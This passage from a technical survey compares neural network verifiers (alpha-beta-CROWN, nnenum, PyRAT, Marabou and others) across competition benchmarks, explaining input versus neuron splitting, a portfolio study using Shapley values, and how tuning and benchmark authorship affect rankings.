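nnenum's advantage did not last. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both settled all 186 instances in 2025, and alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT did so in 2026. nnenum settled 183 in 2026 and had one incorrect result. On one property it took 61.5 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 2.3 and PyRAT 1.8, both on GPU machines.

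On ACAS Xu in 2022, MN-BaB proved 110 properties to alpha-beta-CROWN's 139, although both tools could split the input region, a method suited to this benchmark. ACAS Xu was unscored that year, so the team may have had less reason to tune MN-BaB for it. On the scored reinforcement-learning benchmark, the two tools proved the same number of properties.

A problem with few inputs can still be hard to verify. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters, but each property covers a ring-shaped part of the state space instead of a small box around one point, so a verifier may have to divide that region into very many pieces.

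The cGAN networks have five inputs, which feed an image generator. A second network then estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each proved eight properties, NeuralSAT proved four, and CORA and NNV proved none. A verifier can easily split the ranges of five inputs, but it must still compute a good bound through a deep network for each piece.

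### A specialist on lattice networks

A two-level lattice (TLL) network computes linear functions of its input, takes the minimum over each of several sets of these functions, and outputs the maximum of those minima. The benchmark networks have two inputs, one output and up to 64 linear functions. General verifiers receive them as fully connected ReLU networks in which most weights are 0.

FastBATLLNN uses the original structure. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds c.

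1. For each linear function, draw the line ℓ_i(x) = c in the input plane.
2. Within each region between the lines, every function stays either above or below c, so the output does too.
3. Check each region once.

With two inputs, 64 lines create at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. According to the tool's team in Müller and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed, but it grows quickly with more inputs. With five inputs, the same 64 functions could create 8.3 million regions.

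FastBATLLNN beat every general tool on this benchmark in 2022, but its lead over the best of them came only from speed bonuses. In 2026, five general tools settled all 32 instances, so a specialist could at best have tied with them. Knowing the networks' structure made verification faster, but general methods were already good enough for networks of this size.

### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

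Splitting the input region narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. In the small network of the earlier sections, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and both neurons are unstable when x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1]. Splitting each range in half gives four boxes, and one neuron is stable in each. In the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z1 is never negative, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. The upper bounds on y in the other three boxes are also at most 2.5, which proves the property y ≤ 2.5.

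But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Boxes after halving every input once |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 2 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 32 |
| CIFAR bias field | 16 | 65,536 |
| safeNLP | 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | a number with 925 digits |

These numbers show why input splitting is practical for controllers but impractical for most image classifiers, even though a verifier need not halve every input and can close many boxes early. It works best when there are few inputs and many unstable neurons, and when the property holds with some margin. It also suits curved functions, which neuron splits cannot make exact either.

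Neuron splitting is better for ReLU networks with many inputs if the bounds leave few neurons unstable or close most branches early. It can also prove a property that holds with no margin, because the cases eventually become exact. The choice is less clear between these extremes, as with the safeNLP networks, which have 30 inputs and a single layer of 128 ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck proved 418 properties there, PyRAT 387, Bright 278 and CORA 258.

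Several verifiers can split both inputs and neurons. OVAL normally split neurons but could split inputs instead when a network had few inputs. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA splits both at the same time.

### Large and unusual networks

Verifiers that compute linear bounds on a GPU lead on large image classifiers, where input splitting and linear programs both take too long. The 2026 CIFAR-100 networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters. NeuralSAT placed third on that benchmark and proved 104 properties, 23 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN.

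Bright's results show how much of this performance comes from the published methods behind its bounds. It proved 89 CIFAR-100 and 104 TinyImageNet properties, 70 and 75 percent of alpha-beta-CROWN's totals. Cuts, better branching, tuning and more mature code could all contribute to the rest.

A GPU alone did not guarantee better results. In 2021, VeriNet ran on a CPU and proved 48 properties on the CIFAR-10 ResNet benchmark, more than ERAN's 43. nnenum also did well on VGGNet16 in 2022 without a GPU, but it had no results on that benchmark in 2026, when four tools on GPU machines proved 15 to 18 of the 18 properties.

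Many tools could not handle the networks in the third group of benchmarks. Only three tools have results on traffic signs, whose networks use the sign function, and only five on YOLO, where a property concerns a whole set of predicted boxes. Alpha-beta-CROWN's general library of bounding rules gives it an advantage here that has little to do with how it searches.

### Do the verifiers complement each other?

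A ranking doesn't show whether a lower-ranked tool solves instances that the winner misses. König (2025) studied this in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, using eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. The verifiers tried to prove or refute robustness for 100 images per network, first with ε = 0.012 and then with eight other values from 0.004 to 0.04.

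Each tool used its default settings and had up to an hour per instance. The five CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory each, and the three GPU tools ran on cards with 11 GB. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

König measured each verifier's value to a portfolio, a set of verifiers that run in parallel. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of verifier v is

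s(V) − s(V without v),

the number of instances that only v solves. The Shapley value is the average number of instances v adds over all possible orders in which the verifiers could join the portfolio.

Suppose verifier A solves 10 instances, and verifier B solves the same 10 and two more. A's marginal contribution is 0 and B's is 2. A adds 10 instances if it joins first and none if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5, while B's is (12 + 2)/2 = 7. A tool can therefore have a high Shapley value even if it solves nothing that the others cannot.

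The table gives König's results for ReLU networks without max pooling at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset. Marginal contributions (MC) and Shapley values are calculated separately for CPU and GPU tools. BaDNB is part of the OVAL framework, and BaBSB and Neurify are older CPU verifiers.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | MC | Shapley | CIFAR-10 solved | MC | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
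| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

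König concludes that the top verifiers strongly complement each other and that no single one represents the state of the art. On MNIST, combining them gives a modest gain. The three GPU tools together solved 2,308 instances, 61 more than alpha-beta-CROWN alone. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet solved with the full hour.

The differences on CIFAR-10 are larger, but partly because of software problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with errors, mostly undefined, on many of these instances, while BaDNB could run nearly all the networks. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU tool solved, 2,262 had counterexamples. The results are useful for choosing a tool to run without modification, but they are weaker evidence of which method gives better bounds.

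Marabou better illustrates how methods complement each other. Its relative performance improved as ε grew, and across all nine values of ε it solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool solved. König also compared CPU and GPU tools at equal cost by cutting the GPU time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN still solved the most instances on the MNIST ReLU networks, but Marabou made the largest marginal contribution.

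König then applied the same measures to the 2022 competition, leaving out CGDTest because it is incomplete and gave many wrong answers. The CPU tools complemented each other on convolutional and residual networks, where Marabou alone solved 91 instances and VeraPak alone solved 42. The GPU tools did not complement each other, since MN-BaB and VeriNet had marginal contributions of 0 in every category, while alpha-beta-CROWN's were 66 on complex networks, 28 on convolutional and residual ones, and 11 on fully connected ones.

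Marabou solved 36 convolutional or residual instances that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for alpha-beta-CROWN. This result needs caution because König credits Marabou with 122 solved instances in this category, but Marabou's team listed only two such benchmarks, with 128 instances between them, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved just 94 properties on those two. Either Marabou also ran on benchmarks missing from its list, or some of its answers may have been wrong without any tool refuting them.

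The Shapley values for this combined comparison are also unreliable. By definition they should add up to the number of instances that at least one tool solved, which is more than 300, but König's add up to 19.

König attributes the difference between the two sets of results mainly to the number and variety of networks, since the competition had only 17 image classifiers. Tuning is another likely cause, because competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks and so avoid many of the errors and poor settings that users encounter with the defaults.

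### Breadth, tuning and benchmark authorship

A tool's rank can depend more on how many kinds of network it supports than on how well it performs on each. In 2026, NNV came fifth with results on 19 regular benchmarks, CORA sixth with 13, and Bright seventh with 11. On the eight benchmarks where all three have results, the order is reversed, with Bright averaging 97 points, CORA 91 and NNV 81. Supporting many kinds of network is valuable to users, but a comparison of methods should use only the benchmarks on which all the tools have results.

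Manual tuning also makes the results harder to interpret. The MN-BaB and NNV teams both adapt their approaches to each benchmark, so their scores reflect their skill at configuring the tools as well as the tools themselves.

The organisers limit tuning by keeping the final test instances secret until the teams have fixed their settings. Some benchmarks come with a script that generates new instances from a random seed, so teams cannot prepare for particular images. They can still tune for the networks, and ACAS Xu has the same networks and properties every year. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

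Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. In 2026, the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track: NN4Sys (jointly), ViT, LSNC-ReLU, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO and SoundnessBench. A team can unintentionally favour its own tool by proposing the kinds of problem it already works on.

The teams' vote on benchmarks provides some protection, but in 2026 it kept only six of the 30 proposed benchmarks out of the regular track.

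Teams often lose on their own benchmarks, which is better evidence against a strong home advantage. Seven teams proposed benchmarks in 2021, and only alpha-beta-CROWN and OVAL won theirs. ERAN came third on its own benchmark, Marabou came fifth on its own, and NNV scored below zero on its team's benchmark. In 2026, even SuperSimple beat CORA on the CORA benchmark.

In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 regular benchmarks that its team did not propose, and lost points on only three that its team did propose. The table splits the total scores between these two groups of benchmarks.

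| Tool | Alpha-beta-CROWN team's 7 benchmarks | Other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

Without its own seven benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN would still have won, with a slightly larger lead over vibecheck. But those benchmarks account for half of its 530-point lead over PyRAT, although they make up less than a third of the track. They may be harder and so separate the tools more, but they also favour the design that alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck share.
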